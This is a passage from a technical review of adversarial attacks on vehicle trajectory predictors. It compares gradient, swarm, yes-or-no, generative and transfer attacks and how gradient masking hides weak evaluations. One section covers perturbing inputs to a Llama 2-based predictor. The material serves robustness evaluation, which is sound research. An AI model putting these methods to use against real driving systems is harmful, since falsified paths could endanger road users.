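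White-box and black-box errors need to be compared scene by scene. Suppose a white-box attack causes errors of 6 m and 2 m in two scenes, and a black-box attack causes 3 m and 4 m. The white-box attack has the higher mean error, 4 m against 3.5 m, but in the second scene it falls at least 2 m short of the largest achievable error.

The argument also fails if the black-box attack was allowed paths that the white-box attack was not. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) ran two white-box attacks on the same undefended AgentFormer, both with a bound of 1 m. Their own attack raised the ADE from 1.86 to 8.57 m, while Zhang and colleagues' older attack raised it only to 3.34 m. They attribute the gap to the older attack's additional limits. Their attack limits only how far each coordinate may move, so it can put one position 1 m to the left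 and the next 1 m to the right. A car driving that path at two samples a second would need a lateral acceleration of 16 m/s². Any black-box attack with the same freedom would probably beat Zhang and colleagues' white-box attack, even if that attack's gradients were working properly.

If the white-box attack maximises the ADE and the black-box attack maximises leftward deviation, the black-box attack will often score higher on leftward deviation. The remedy is to aim the white-box attack at leftward deviation too. But if both attacks are scored by ADE and the black-box attack still scores higher, the white-box attack has failed to maximise the ADE, as one of Schumann and colleagues' attacks did.

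### Forecasts that depend on random draws

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) distinguish three ways a model can make its gradients unreliable. The gradients can be missing or wrong, they can vary randomly, or they can vanish or explode in a very long computation. In trajectory predictors, randomness is the most obvious problem to check for, since several standard models draw random numbers for every forecast.

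AgentFormer computes a mean and a spread from the history, then draws a latent code (a short list of numbers) from the normal distribution with that mean and spread. A decoder turns the code and the history into a path, so five codes give five paths. Social-GAN works similarly but draws its codes from a fixed distribution. An attack that draws one code per step gets the gradient for that code, and the next code may give a different gradient.

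For a small example, suppose the attacker can shift one past position to the left by $\delta$, and the leftward deviation of the forecast is

$$D = (2 + 3z)\,\delta ,$$

where $z$ is a latent code from the standard normal distribution. Averaged over $z$, each centimetre of shift adds 2 cm of deviation, so the attacker should move left. But the derivative for a single draw is $2 + 3z$. If the draw is $z = -1.5$, the derivative is −2.5, and the attack moves right. This happens whenever $z$ is below −2/3, which is the case in 25% of draws.

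With steps of equal size, an attack that goes the wrong way a quarter of the time still advances at half speed on average. After 20 steps, the chance that it has made no net progress is under 2%. After two steps it is about 44%, because the steps cancel in 38% of cases and both go the wrong way in 6%. Noise of this kind therefore weakens an attack with few steps much more than one with many. Adversarial training has to attack the model afresh throughout training, so it uses few steps. Cao and colleagues use two steps for training and 20 for testing.

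They avoid the noise with what they call the deterministic attack. It replaces the random code with the mean of the distribution from which the model would have drawn it:

$$\max_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}} \;\big\lVert f(H+\Delta,\ \hat z) - Y \big\rVert^2, \qquad \hat z = \mu(H+\Delta),$$

where $f$ is the decoder together with the network that encodes the history, $\mu$ computes the mean code and $Y$ is the true future. The mean itself depends on the altered history, so the gradient also includes the effect of the attack on the code. In the example, setting $z = 0$ gives a derivative of 2 at every step.

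Cao and colleagues compare it with two other attacks that avoid sampling but target only part of the model. The context attack moves the encoded history as far as possible from its original value, which may produce changes that don't affect the decoder's output. The latent attack pushes apart the distributions of the latent code before and after the change. As published, its formula uses the distribution computed from both the past and the true future. The model uses that distribution in training, but it forecasts without the true future and draws from a different one, so the latent attack targets a component that isn't directly used in the forecast.

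They found the deterministic attack the most effective of the three on a normally trained AgentFormer that was reduced to one layer and given no map. They also trained the model against each attack. The table gives the ADE under attack, in metres, for two bounds on the deviation.

| Attack used in training | Bound 0.5 m | Bound 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.86 | 11.53 |
| Sampled objective | 5.44 | 9.20 |
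| Latent attack | 4.10 | 4.71 |
| Context attack | 3.94 | 4.78 |
| Deterministic attack | 3.88 | 4.35 |

The differences between the last three rows are small. The test also seems to use the deterministic attack, which favours the model that trained on it. Carlini and colleagues warn against this practice because a model can adapt to one attack without becoming robust to others. The clearest difference is between the sampled objective and the rows below it. This is consistent with random codes weakening the attack during training, although the objectives also differ in other ways. Cao and colleagues don't compare the deterministic attack with a sampled attack of 20 or 100 steps on the same model, so we don't know how much sampling would weaken the attack in a well-run test.

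Using the mean code can also give misleading results. If the deviation in the example were $z^2\delta$, its derivative with respect to $\delta$ would be zero at $z = 0$, and the deterministic attack would not leave its starting point, even though the derivative averages 1 over all draws. Something similar could happen in a model where the mean code produces a straight path and the other codes produce the turns.

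Averaging over draws handles both cases. The method, expectation over transformation, rests on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_{\Delta}\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[E(H+\Delta, z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla_{\Delta} E(H+\Delta, z)\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_{\Delta} E(H+\Delta, z_j).$$

Averaging the gradient over ten draws per step reduces the share of steps that go the wrong way in the first example from 25% to 1.8%. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws were enough to defeat an image classifier that switched off random neurons as a defence. Its developers had tested it with a single gradient step on a single draw. Averaging over ten draws reduced its accuracy to zero at the largest bound tested.

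The attack must use new random draws at every step. Another defence that Athalye and colleagues examined resized and padded each image at random, and its developers had tested it against a small fixed set of random patterns. The model kept 32.8% accuracy under that attack, because the altered images worked only against those patterns. With fresh draws, accuracy fell to zero. For a predictor scored on the closest of five paths, one draw should be a set of five latent codes, and the attack should average the gradient of the best-of-five error over several such sets. Cao and colleagues also use the name "expectation over transformation" for adding up the errors over a fixed series of forecasts made at successive moments in a drive. That makes one adversarial path work at several moments, but it doesn't by itself average over latent codes.

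Randomness in the model's forecasts can also make either attack wrongly appear stronger than the other. A search that scores each candidate path once and keeps the highest-scoring one tends to choose a path that scored well partly by chance, and trying more candidates tends to inflate the top score further. A black-box attack with 1,000 queries could therefore appear to beat a gradient attack with 100 steps, even if their final paths were equally effective. Scoring both final paths again on the same set of new random draws removes most of this effect.

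### Failures with exact gradients

A search can also fail on a model with no randomness at all. Many evaluations score only the forecast closest to the truth, and an attack on this score has to maximise a minimum:

$$\max_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \min_{k=1,\dots,K} \big\lVert f_k(H+\Delta) - Y \big\rVert .$$

The gradient reflects only the path currently closest to the truth. Suppose a model returns two paths that end 0.5 m to the left and 0.8 m to the right of the truth, and the attack can shift both together by up to 2 m either way. The score starts at 0.5 m. Following the gradient shifts both paths to the left, which moves the first away from the truth and the second towards it. After 0.15 m, both are 0.65 m from the truth and any small move in either direction lowers the score, so the attack stops. A shift of 2 m to the right would have produced a score of 1.5 m.

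Restarting the search from several random points solves this particular problem. If the starting shift is drawn uniformly at random between the two limits, the search reaches 1.5 m in 37.5% of cases, so the chance that ten starts all miss it is below 1%. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least ten random starts, and Yin and colleagues' SA-Attack uses 20. Zhang and colleagues describe only one start per attack.

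Gradients don't capture the effect of a step whose output jumps. If a predictor rounds each position to a grid, a small shift changes nothing until the position crosses into the next cell, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Zhang and colleagues' evaluation of Trajectron++ contains such a step, because it keeps only the most probable of several paths. The gradient of that path's error reflects how the path moves, but not how close another path is to becoming the most probable. The attack therefore can't use the gradient to aim for a switch to a wrong path, even though such a switch could cause the largest error.

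Athalye and colleagues handle jumps with a method they call backward pass differentiable approximation. The attack runs the model unchanged, but replaces the step that jumps with a smooth function when it computes the gradient. For rounding, that function can just return its input. The resulting gradient usually points in a useful direction, but it is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. When they also used the replacement in the forward run, the attack worked far less well or not at all.

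Their most instructive case is thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy under their own white-box attack. Images that fooled a different model reduced the accuracy to 67%, which by the argument above meant that the white-box attack had failed. Athalye and colleagues used the substitute gradient to reduce it to 30%, lower than for adversarial training without the encoding. The black-box attack had therefore revealed the fault, but only 13 of the 50 percentage points by which the original test overstated accuracy, or about a quarter. Similarly, if a black-box attack on a trajectory predictor does slightly better than a white-box attack, the white-box result could be overstating robustness by much more than the difference between them.

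The search can also be too short to cover the permitted range. With Zhang and colleagues' learning rate of 0.01, Adam moves a coordinate by roughly 1 cm per step if the code works in metres, so 100 steps cover about 1 m. A search that starts near one edge of the permitted 2 m band therefore cannot reach the other.

Cao and colleagues report that their attack levels off at around 20 steps. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking this by doubling the number of steps, which should not raise the attack's success. An attack needs to pass this check, but Croce and Hein show that passing isn't enough. On image classifiers, PGD with a fixed step size levelled off below the best known value at every step size they tried, even with 1,000 steps. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps twice as large as the bound. At set checkpoints it halves them if fewer than three quarters of recent steps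 raised the loss, or if the best value has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point so far. Cao and colleagues cite this work for the adaptive steps in their own attack. Even so, a flat curve shows only that one search has stopped improving, and the attack on the two-path model above would also have produced a flat curve.

A common problem with classifiers is that when the model is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the usual loss can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein found a defended model where this happened at nearly every pixel, and dividing the model's raw scores by a constant made PGD work much better. Trajectory predictors mostly avoid this problem because the gradient of an error in metres doesn't vanish in this way. But an attack on the probabilities of the predicted paths could run into it, since models usually compute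 those probabilities with a softmax, as classifiers do.

### Signs that the gradients are unreliable

Athalye and colleagues list five behaviours that point to gradient masking. They call gradients obfuscated when a defence's design makes the masking unavoidable. Carlini and colleagues add the doubling test. All six checks were written for classifiers and need some adapting for trajectory prediction.

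| Warning sign | Check on a predictor |
|---|---|
| One large gradient step causes more error than many small ones | Run both on the same scenes with the same limits |
| A black-box attack beats the white-box attack | Compare the errors scene by scene |
| Random changes beat the white-box attack | Score 100,000 random feasible paths in a few scenes |
| Looser limits don't increase the error | Repeat the attack at several bounds, such as 0.2, 0.5 and 1 m |
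| Some forecasts stay accurate without any limits | Remove the limits and look for scenes with a small error |
| Twice as many steps still increase the error | Double the steps until the result stops changing |

Zhang and colleagues' white-box attack passes the test with looser limits, since its error grows steadily as the limits loosen. The test without limits is weak for predictors because most of them forecast movement relative to the car's current position, so moving the whole history by 100 m moves the forecast by about 100 m. An attack that fails even this test probably has a bug. Random search is far more useful for predictors than for images because a path on nuScenes has only eight coordinates. A grid with four values for each has 65,536 points, which a small model can process quickly.

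None of these signs is conclusive. Carlini and colleagues stress that a useless defence can pass every check on their list, while some of the strongest defences fail at least one. They also note that gradient-free attacks do badly on models with random components. On a predictor that samples its forecasts, randomness may therefore weaken both attacks, and the white-box attack can outperform the black-box one even when its gradients are poor. They advise fixing the random numbers first, confirming that the attack succeeds, and only then restoring the randomness.

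Developers of image classifiers often missed these signs. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argued that much of the reported progress against white-box attacks was illusory. Croce and Hein later built AutoAttack, a fixed test suite that combines two versions of Auto-PGD, one other white-box attack, and a gradient-free search called Square Attack. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers, and in all but two cases they measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported.

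This work is six to eight years old, but later researchers still use its methods. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) describes AutoAttack as a well-accepted standard and uses gradient-free attacks to test defences that may mask their gradients. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) applies several of the checks to its own defence. In its tests, white-box attacks were stronger than black-box ones, more steps made the attack stronger, and AutoAttack found little that a purely gradient-based attack had missed. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (July 2026) cites the 2019 checklist and runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images.

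All of these results concern classifiers, and AutoAttack doesn't run unmodified on a trajectory predictor. Its losses require class scores, and its projections are designed for much simpler limits than those on a car's motion. An evaluator has to assemble an equivalent: a gradient attack with adaptive steps and at least ten starts, a second one with a different objective or a search over controls, and a search without gradients.

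If the search without gradients finds a path with higher error than the gradient attack did, starting the gradient attack from that path can help show why. If the error rises further, the gradients are useful there and the earlier runs lacked a good starting point. If it doesn't, the next test is to make small random feasible changes to the same path. If these raise the error, either the gradients are wrong or the return to the feasible set cancels each step. Comparing the error just before and just after that return shows which.

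## Attacking a predictor through its outputs alone

A search without gradients needs a predictor's forecasts and a rule for choosing which path to try next. Zhang and colleagues measure each forecast's error in metres and look for the path that makes it largest. Li and colleagues reduce each forecast to a yes or a no and look for the smallest change to the path that still gets a yes. Their results can't be compared directly because the first search produces an error and the second produces a distance.

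### Searching with a swarm

Zhang and colleagues use particle swarm optimisation, a method from 1995. It keeps a set of candidate changes to the car's history, called particles, and moves all of them at every iteration. Write $\Delta_j$ for the change that particle $j$ currently represents and $m_j$ for its last movement. The standard update is

$$m_j^{(k+1)} = w\,m_j^{(k)} + c_1 r_1\big(b_j - \Delta_j^{(k)}\big) + c_2 r_2\big(g - \Delta_j^{(k)}\big), \qquad \Delta_j^{(k+1)} = \Delta_j^{(k)} + m_j^{(k+1)},$$

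where $b_j$ is the best change this particle has found, $g$ is the best change any particle has found, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are new random numbers between 0 and 1. A particle therefore continues in its old direction while turning towards both of the best known changes. Zhang and colleagues give an inertia weight $w$ of 1.0 and coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3. They don't print the formula, so reading these as $c_1$ and $c_2$ in that order is an assumption.

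This example again uses the simple predictor that extends the car's last movement. If the second-to-last position shifts left by $u$ and the last one by $v$, its prediction deviates to the left by $7.5\,v - 6.5\,u$ on average. The table shows one particle over one iteration with invented values, $r_1 = 0.8$ and $r_2 = 0.5$. All figures are in centimetres.

| | $u$ | $v$ | Leftward deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
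| Current change | 0 | 1 | 7.5 |
| Last movement | 0 | 0.5 | |
| This particle's best | −1 | 1 | 14.0 |
| The swarm's best | −2 | 2 | 28.0 |
| New change | −0.7 | 1.65 | 16.9 |

The new movement in $u$ is 0 + 0.4 × (−1 − 0) + 0.15 × (−2 − 0) = −0.7, and in $v$ it is 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − 1) + 0.15 × (2 − 1) = 0.65. The deviation more than doubles, so the new change replaces the particle's old best. The calculation compares scores and uses no derivatives.

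Every candidate must also satisfy the limits on the car's motion. If the attack shrinks each candidate by the factor $\theta$ before scoring it, as the white-box attack does, the swarm has an advantage over the gradient search. The gradient search ignored the first two positions on this predictor, but the swarm's score depends on them because the attack shrinks smoother paths less. For example, suppose a candidate moves the second-to-last position 2.5 cm to the right and the last one 2.5 cm to the left. Also moving the second of the four positions 1 cm to the right raises the score from 31 to 33 cm under the nuScenes limits.

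If the best known changes all lie at one point, a particle with an inertia weight of 1.0 will on average swing around that point about once every ten iterations without getting closer. The random factors make the swings grow until the limits stop them. With a weight of 0.7, the swings would shrink to about 3% of their original size within 20 iterations. The published settings therefore search widely but are poor at refining a good change. Zhang and colleagues chose them by checking that the loss fell and then stayed low, but if they tracked the best loss so far, it could not have risen again.

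With ten particles and 100 iterations, each attack on a scene takes about 1,000 forecasts. Each of the six error measures needs its own attack, so testing all six takes about 6,000 forecasts per scene. The white-box attack needs at most 100 forecasts and 100 gradients per measure. Running the swarm is still quick for a developer, who can process many candidates at once.

### What the 2022 attack achieved

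Zhang and colleagues ran their white-box attack on ten combinations of predictor and dataset. On average, the attack raised the ADE by 167% and the FDE by 150%. In 62% of the attacks, the average deviation exceeded half a lane width (1.85 m). The table gives the ADE in metres before and after the attack.

| Predictor | Apolloscape | nuScenes | NGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | 2.37 → 5.64 | 5.28 → 7.83 | 5.44 → 7.05 |
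| GRIP++ | 1.97 → 7.14 | 5.46 → 8.32 | 7.29 → 9.24 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 1.31 → 7.11 | 5.31 → 8.73 | 2.31 → 9.64 |
| Trajectron++ with map | – | 2.69 → 6.81 | – |

The average increase of 167% describes none of the predictors well, because the increases range from 27% for GRIP++ on NGSIM to 443% for Trajectron++ on Apolloscape, with a median of about 100%. The attack more than doubled ADE in the five combinations where the unattacked ADE was below 3 m, but raised it by less than two thirds in the other five, where the unattacked ADE was above 5 m.

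These figures are for a single forecast. A vehicle makes a new forecast several times a second, and an attacker who wants to corrupt all of them has to find one path that works at every moment. On Apolloscape, the white-box attack raises the ADE by 239% for a single forecast, compared with 142% over three seconds of forecasts. The share of attacks with an average deviation above 1.85 m falls from 54% to 22%.

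Zhang and colleagues then ran the swarm against FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++ on Apolloscape. They found that it performed about as well as the white-box attack, and they chart the averages for all six measures without giving the numbers. The white-box attack changed the path less, which they attribute to the gradients steering it away from unnecessary changes. They argue that the errors were similar because the search space is two-dimensional, as the attacker only chooses locations, and the limits restrict it further. An attacker can therefore, in their view, search it efficiently without knowing the model.

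### When the search space is no longer small

On Apolloscape, the attacker chooses six locations with two coordinates each, or 12 numbers in total. That is a small search space, so the explanation is plausible for this test. In other settings, the attacker has to choose more numbers within tighter limits. The last column below gives the largest sideways shift of a single position that Zhang and colleagues' limits allow when the car otherwise drives straight at a steady speed.

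| Setting | Altered positions | Numbers to choose | Largest single shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, one forecast | 4 | 8 | 4.5 cm |
| Apolloscape, one forecast | 6 | 12 | 13 cm |
| Apolloscape, three seconds of forecasts | 11 | 22 | 13 cm |
| NGSIM, one forecast | 15 | 30 | 2.5 mm |

The limit on how fast lateral acceleration can change determines the last column. This limit is tighter on NGSIM, where the higher sampling rate reduces the permitted shift further. Gradual changes spread over several positions can be far larger than 2.5 mm, but a random candidate is rarely gradual, so the shrinking step would reduce most of the swarm's candidates on NGSIM to almost nothing. Tight limits make the feasible set smaller and can also make it harder to search. Among the three datasets, this matters least on Apolloscape. The predictor in Baidu's Apollo 6.0 takes two seconds of history at ten samples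 a second, or 20 positions and 40 numbers.

Searching over acceleration and curvature would probably help a swarm attack as much as it helped the gradient attack of Cao and colleagues. The agreement between the two position-based attacks on Apolloscape doesn't show that either is close to the worst case, because both shrink their changes in the same way and can miss the same harmful paths.

Zheng and colleagues use a swarm to attack maps, where the search space is larger. They write that choosing a separate change for every pixel of an image map would be extremely difficult for a swarm, so on those maps it only places a few rectangles. On maps stored as coordinates, the swarm added much less error than the white-box attack did under the same limits, which contradicts their description of it as effective in finding optimal solutions. The swarm used 100 particles for 100 iterations, or 10,000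 forecasts, ten times as many as the attack on Apolloscape used.

On Apolloscape, attacking several cars at once would add 12 numbers to the search for each extra car. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues alter more than one car. Altering a second car may do little to change the forecast for the first. When Zhang and colleagues removed half or all of the other road users from the scenes, the error under white-box attack hardly changed. Altering several cars could still help an attack that targets their forecasts together.

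When forecasts are random, a swarm also has the problem of lucky scores described earlier. Suppose 1,000 candidates all cause a true average error of 2 m, and the model's random draws add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The best score would then be about 3.6 m on average, and every particle would turn towards the path that received it by chance. Averaging each candidate's score over ten draws lowers this to about 2.4 m, but the same budget then covers only 100 candidates. Zhang and colleagues' comparison mostly avoids the problem because it scores a single path from each predictor rather than a random sample.

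When Cao and colleagues call black-box optimisation "slow and unreliable", they are referring to AdvSim, a 2021 method that tests a complete driving system by placing dangerous vehicles in a traffic scene. Their remark is sometimes cited against these findings, but each AdvSim trial involves more than one run of a predictor, so AdvSim's speed is a poor guide to the swarm's. Cao and colleagues didn't test a query attack of their own, so they provide no measurement that contradicts the result on Apolloscape.

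### Searching with yes-or-no answers

DTP-Attack, by Li and colleagues, starts from a path that already fools the predictor and brings it closer to the original path. A path counts as fooling the predictor if the chosen error measure exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 2 m for false turns to either side and 3 m for false acceleration or braking. For average displacement error (ADE), it is 7.5 m on nuScenes and 3.5 m on Apolloscape.

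The search then runs as follows:

1. Try random paths until one gets a yes, and move it towards the original path.
2. Take a random sideways step, perpendicular to the straight line between the current change and no change at all. If the answer is no, reduce the sideways step size by 5% and try again.
3. Take a step straight towards the original path. If the answer is no, reduce this step size by 10% and try again.
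4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the forward step size falls below one millionth, the distance stops changing, or 1,000 repetitions have passed.

The simple predictor shows why the sideways step is necessary. If the threshold is a leftward deviation of 50 cm and the starting path shifts only the last position, by 10 cm, the deviation is 75 cm and the answer is yes. Moving the path straight towards the original can reduce the shift only to about 6.7 cm, where the deviation falls to 50 cm and any further reduction would change the answer to no.

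A sideways step now also changes the second-to-last position. Moving that position 2 cm to the left lowers the deviation to 37 cm, and the answer is no. Moving it 2 cm to the right raises the deviation to 63 cm, and the answer is yes. The attack can then move the path back towards the original until the deviation is 50 cm again, which leaves a total change of 5.5 cm. The smallest change that can reach the threshold is 5.0 cm, so the attack is close to it after two forward steps and one sideways step.

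Li and colleagues say they adjust the sideways step size so that about half of these steps get a yes, but their printed algorithm only ever reduces it. The stopping test also contains an error. It ends the search when the new distance minus the old one is below a tiny positive number, which is true whenever the path gets closer. They presumably meant the absolute difference, and anyone implementing the attack from the printed algorithm would need to correct this.

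They present the method as suitable for real-world attackers, who see only yes-or-no answers. On the road, though, an attacker would have to infer those answers from something like the vehicle's braking, and one wrong answer could ruin the search. If the vehicle brakes for another reason, the attack accepts a path that doesn't fool the predictor. Step 2 may then never get another yes, however small the steps become, and the printed algorithm has no condition for ending that loop.

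### Reading the DTP-Attack results

Li and colleagues tested five combinations of predictor and dataset. An attack aimed at a false manoeuvre succeeds if it gets a yes and the path satisfies the vehicle limits from Yin and colleagues. Success rates range from 41% to 81%. The attacks on accuracy raise the ADE to between 1.9 and 4.2 times its original value.

| Predictor and dataset | Success, false manoeuvres | ADE before → after (m) | ADE threshold (m) | Average change to the path (m) |
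|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++, nuScenes | 81% | 4.34 → 8.27 | 7.5 | 0.21 |
| GRIP++, Apolloscape | 76% | 1.66 → 4.68 | 3.5 | 0.29 |
| Trajectron++ without map, nuScenes | 78% | 3.84 → 8.15 | 7.5 | 0.12 |
| Trajectron++ without map, Apolloscape | 80% | 1.00 → 4.23 | 3.5 | 0.36 |
| Trajectron++ with map, nuScenes | 41% | 1.99 → 4.05 | 7.5 | 0.45 |

The method largely determines the errors in the third column. It moves each path towards the original until the error is only just above the threshold, so a higher threshold would have produced higher errors. The factor of 4.2 is for Trajectron++ on Apolloscape, which has the smallest unattacked error of the five. Any search that stops at a fixed error would produce errors that are close to the threshold and vary little across scenes, though Li and colleagues cite both properties as evidence that the attack is easy to control.

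Some scenes may need no attack. GRIP++ has a mean unattacked ADE of 4.34 m on nuScenes, so in a few scenes its error could easily exceed the 7.5 m threshold on the original path. That path would then count as a successful attack without any change. Including such scenes would raise the average error above the threshold and make the average change look smaller. Li and colleagues don't explain how they handled them.

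The average ADE of 4.05 m in the last row is far below the 7.5 m threshold, so either most of these attacks failed or Li and colleagues used a lower threshold for this model. If failed attacks left the error unchanged and successful ones raised it to 7.5 m, about 37% succeeded.

For the false manoeuvres on the same model, the average deviation is just above the threshold in all four directions, but only 41% of the attacks count as successful. The averages may cover only the successful attacks. If they also include the failures, most of the rejected paths fooled the predictor but broke the vehicle limits, which would undermine the claim that a path stays drivable simply because it stays close to the original.

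The size of the changes is also somewhat uncertain, because Li and colleagues call the figures in the last column a mean squared error but give them in metres. If the figures are squared, 0.45 means a typical deviation of 0.67 m. In one illustrated run, the figure falls from 9.48 to exactly half in a single query, which is what would happen if it were a distance and the first step halved it. Their abstract gives the 0.45 m limit for the false manoeuvres, but they report these sizes only for the attacks on accuracy.

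#### The comparison with other black-box attacks

Li and colleagues compare DTP-Attack with Zhang and colleagues' swarm attack and with Simple Black-box Attack, a method for attacking image classifiers. To make the comparison fair, they run DTP-Attack first and then limit the other two to the range of changes it used. They report that DTP-Attack beats both on all measures.

This gives DTP-Attack a large advantage, because it has already looked for the smallest change that reaches the threshold. In the example above, it ended with a change of 5.5 cm. Changes up to that size can produce a deviation of at most 55 cm, so even a perfect search would exceed the 50 cm threshold by only about 10%. The swarm is designed to find the largest error within a given limit, but this limit allows almost no error beyond the threshold. A fairer test would give all three attacks the same limit in advance, such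 as 1 m, and compare the resulting errors.

The query counts are unclear too. Li and colleagues allow each method 1,000 queries per scene, but DTP-Attack needs at least two queries for each repetition and may run for 1,000 repetitions. The run they illustrate used 2,007 queries. If the results in the table come from similar runs, DTP-Attack could use about twice as many queries as the other methods. The extra queries may not have mattered much, since Li and colleagues report that most of the reduction in the size of the change happens within the first 300.

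Li and colleagues also argue that score-based attacks can't produce false manoeuvres because these attacks can only reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues had already used deviation to the left, right, front and rear as attack objectives in 2022, with the same formula. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors* (Tan, Wang and Kantaros, 2023) presents an attack that aims for a forecast the attacker chooses. Li and colleagues cite both works.

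DTP-Attack is more convincing when it argues that particle swarm optimisation suits unconstrained problems and gets stuck when the vehicle's motion has hard limits. The shrinking step can cause this, but a comparison within bounds that DTP-Attack chose can't show how often it happens.

The DTP-Attack paper doesn't compare its attack with any white-box attack, so its results don't show whether a white-box test would have found the same weaknesses. Comparing its errors with those in Zhang and colleagues' paper can't settle this, because DTP-Attack was aiming for an ADE of 3.5 m. On Apolloscape, GRIP++ reaches an ADE of 7.14 m in Zhang and colleagues' paper and 4.68 m in the DTP-Attack paper.

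An evaluator can make the comparison by treating the distance as the result. If DTP-Attack finds a change of size $r$ that causes an error above the threshold $\tau$, then

$$E^{*}(\mathcal{C}_r) > \tau,$$

where $\mathcal{C}_r$ contains all changes no larger than $r$. A white-box attack confined to $\mathcal{C}_r$ should therefore also exceed $\tau$. If it doesn't, it has missed a path that the yes-or-no search found. Both attacks must measure size in the same way, and any limits on acceleration and steering must apply to both. Repeating the test at several thresholds gives a curve of error against size. Li and colleagues already ran such a series, with ADE thresholds from 4 to 8 m, and found that lower thresholds need smaller changes.

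### Language models and generated paths

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, attack a predictor built on the language model Llama 2, which receives the traffic scene as text. They change one feature of one neighbouring car, such as its speed, by up to 10%. The search method is differential evolution, which builds each new candidate from three existing ones:

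$$x_{\text{new}} = x_1 + 0.5\,(x_2 - x_3).$$

It usually passes the new values to a trial candidate, which replaces an old candidate if it causes a larger loss. With five candidates and up to ten rounds, the attack needs only about 50 queries. On 1,000 highway scenes, the prediction error four seconds ahead rises from 0.70 to 0.90 m. The F1 score for forecasting lane changes, which combines precision and recall, falls from 92 to 81.

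It is unclear how much the search method contributes. Each candidate contains a feature's number and the size of the change to that feature. The formula treats the feature number as a quantity, so features 3, 8 and 2 combine into feature 6, which may have nothing in common with them. Wang and Liu compare the attack with random changes, which had no clear effect. But they describe these as single random choices, whereas the attack keeps the most damaging of about 50 attempts. A better comparison would use the most damaging of 50 random changes.

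The setting is called black-box because the attacker doesn't see the model's parameters. The attacker still needs the predicted positions and the true future positions to compute the loss. The attack changes a car's reported speed without changing its positions, which driving alone can't do, so the attacker has to falsify sensor readings or messages between vehicles. The feasible perturbations are therefore quite different from those available to an attacker driving in the next lane.

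In a generative attack, the attacker trains a neural network to turn a normal history into a harmful one. The trained network alters each new history in a single pass, so the attacker doesn't need a new search for every scene. *EL-Attack* (Bai, Tian and colleagues, 2025) trains such a network on the Argoverse dataset against a predictor called VectorNet. The network compresses the history into a short code that separates spacing from steering intention, adds noise to the code and decodes it into a new history. Its training loss rewards forecasts that enter the space in front of the automated vehicle.

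Once its network is trained, the attack needs no queries to the predictor. But the training loss depends on VectorNet's forecasts, so the usual way of training the network would pass gradients through VectorNet, which requires white-box access. The network's input also includes the true future paths of both the attacking car and the automated vehicle. On the road, the attacker would have to guess how the automated vehicle will move.

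Bai and colleagues report success in 89% of 250 tests on VectorNet. They also use the trained network for transfer attacks on two other predictors, with success rates of 88% on TNT and 42% on Traj-LLM, which uses a language model.

Bai and colleagues' comparison with earlier attacks includes baseline errors identical to ones that Cao and colleagues had already published for different predictors on a different dataset. For VectorNet, Bai and colleagues report an ADE of 2.34 m and an FDE of 4.78 m under Zhang and colleagues' attack, and 1.88 m and 3.89 m under the corrected version. Cao and colleagues report the same four values for AgentFormer with map on nuScenes. For TNT under the corrected attack, Bai and colleagues report errors of 1.93 m and 4.26 m, which match Cao and colleagues' values for Trajectron++ with map. A coincidence is very unlikely, so these baseline errors are unreliable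 until Bai and colleagues explain where they come from.

Fan, Wang and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Attack on Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles with Generative Adversarial Networks*, train one network to generate attack paths while another is trained to distinguish them from real driving. A vehicle model then adjusts the generated paths so that a car can drive them. On three public datasets, they report a stronger effect than one earlier attack. Li and colleagues call this attack score-based, but they use the same term for white-box gradient attacks, so the label doesn't show what access the attack needs. Training a generator to cause prediction errors takes either gradients from a predictor or many queries, and a report of such an attack should count both.

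The table compares the access that the other attacks need. The last column counts forecasts for one scene and one objective.

| Attack | Needed from the target | Also needed | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, swarm | Predicted positions | True future | About 1,000 |
| Zheng and colleagues, swarm | Predicted positions | True future, access to the map server | 1,500 (image maps) or 10,000 (coordinate maps) |
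| Li and colleagues | Yes or no, computed from predicted positions | True future | 1,000 to about 2,000 |
| Wang and Liu | Predicted positions | True future, access to sensor data or messages | About 50 |
| Bai and colleagues, on VectorNet | Probably gradients, during training | True futures of both cars | None after training |
| Bai and colleagues, on other predictors | Nothing | A trained generator, true futures of both cars | None |

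## Attacking a predictor with trajectories made on another model

A transfer attack needs no answers from the target, because the attacker does all the searching on a surrogate model. It has four steps:

1. Get a surrogate, either by downloading a published predictor or by training one on public recordings.
2. Attack the surrogate. The attacker has its weights, so this is usually a white-box attack.
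3. Keep the path that causes the largest error on the surrogate.
4. Give that path to the target, unchanged, and measure the target's error.

Write $E_S$ for the error of the surrogate and $E_T$ for the error of the target. The attack computes

$$\Delta_S = \arg\max_{\Delta \,\in\, \mathcal{C}} E_S(H+\Delta)$$

and the evaluator reports $E_T(H+\Delta_S)$. The limits in $\mathcal{C}$ apply to the path and not to the model, so a path that is drivable in the attack on the surrogate is drivable for the target too. The test costs one forecast per scene, and like a query attack it can turn up a path that a white-box attack on the target missed.

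### What the attacker has to guess

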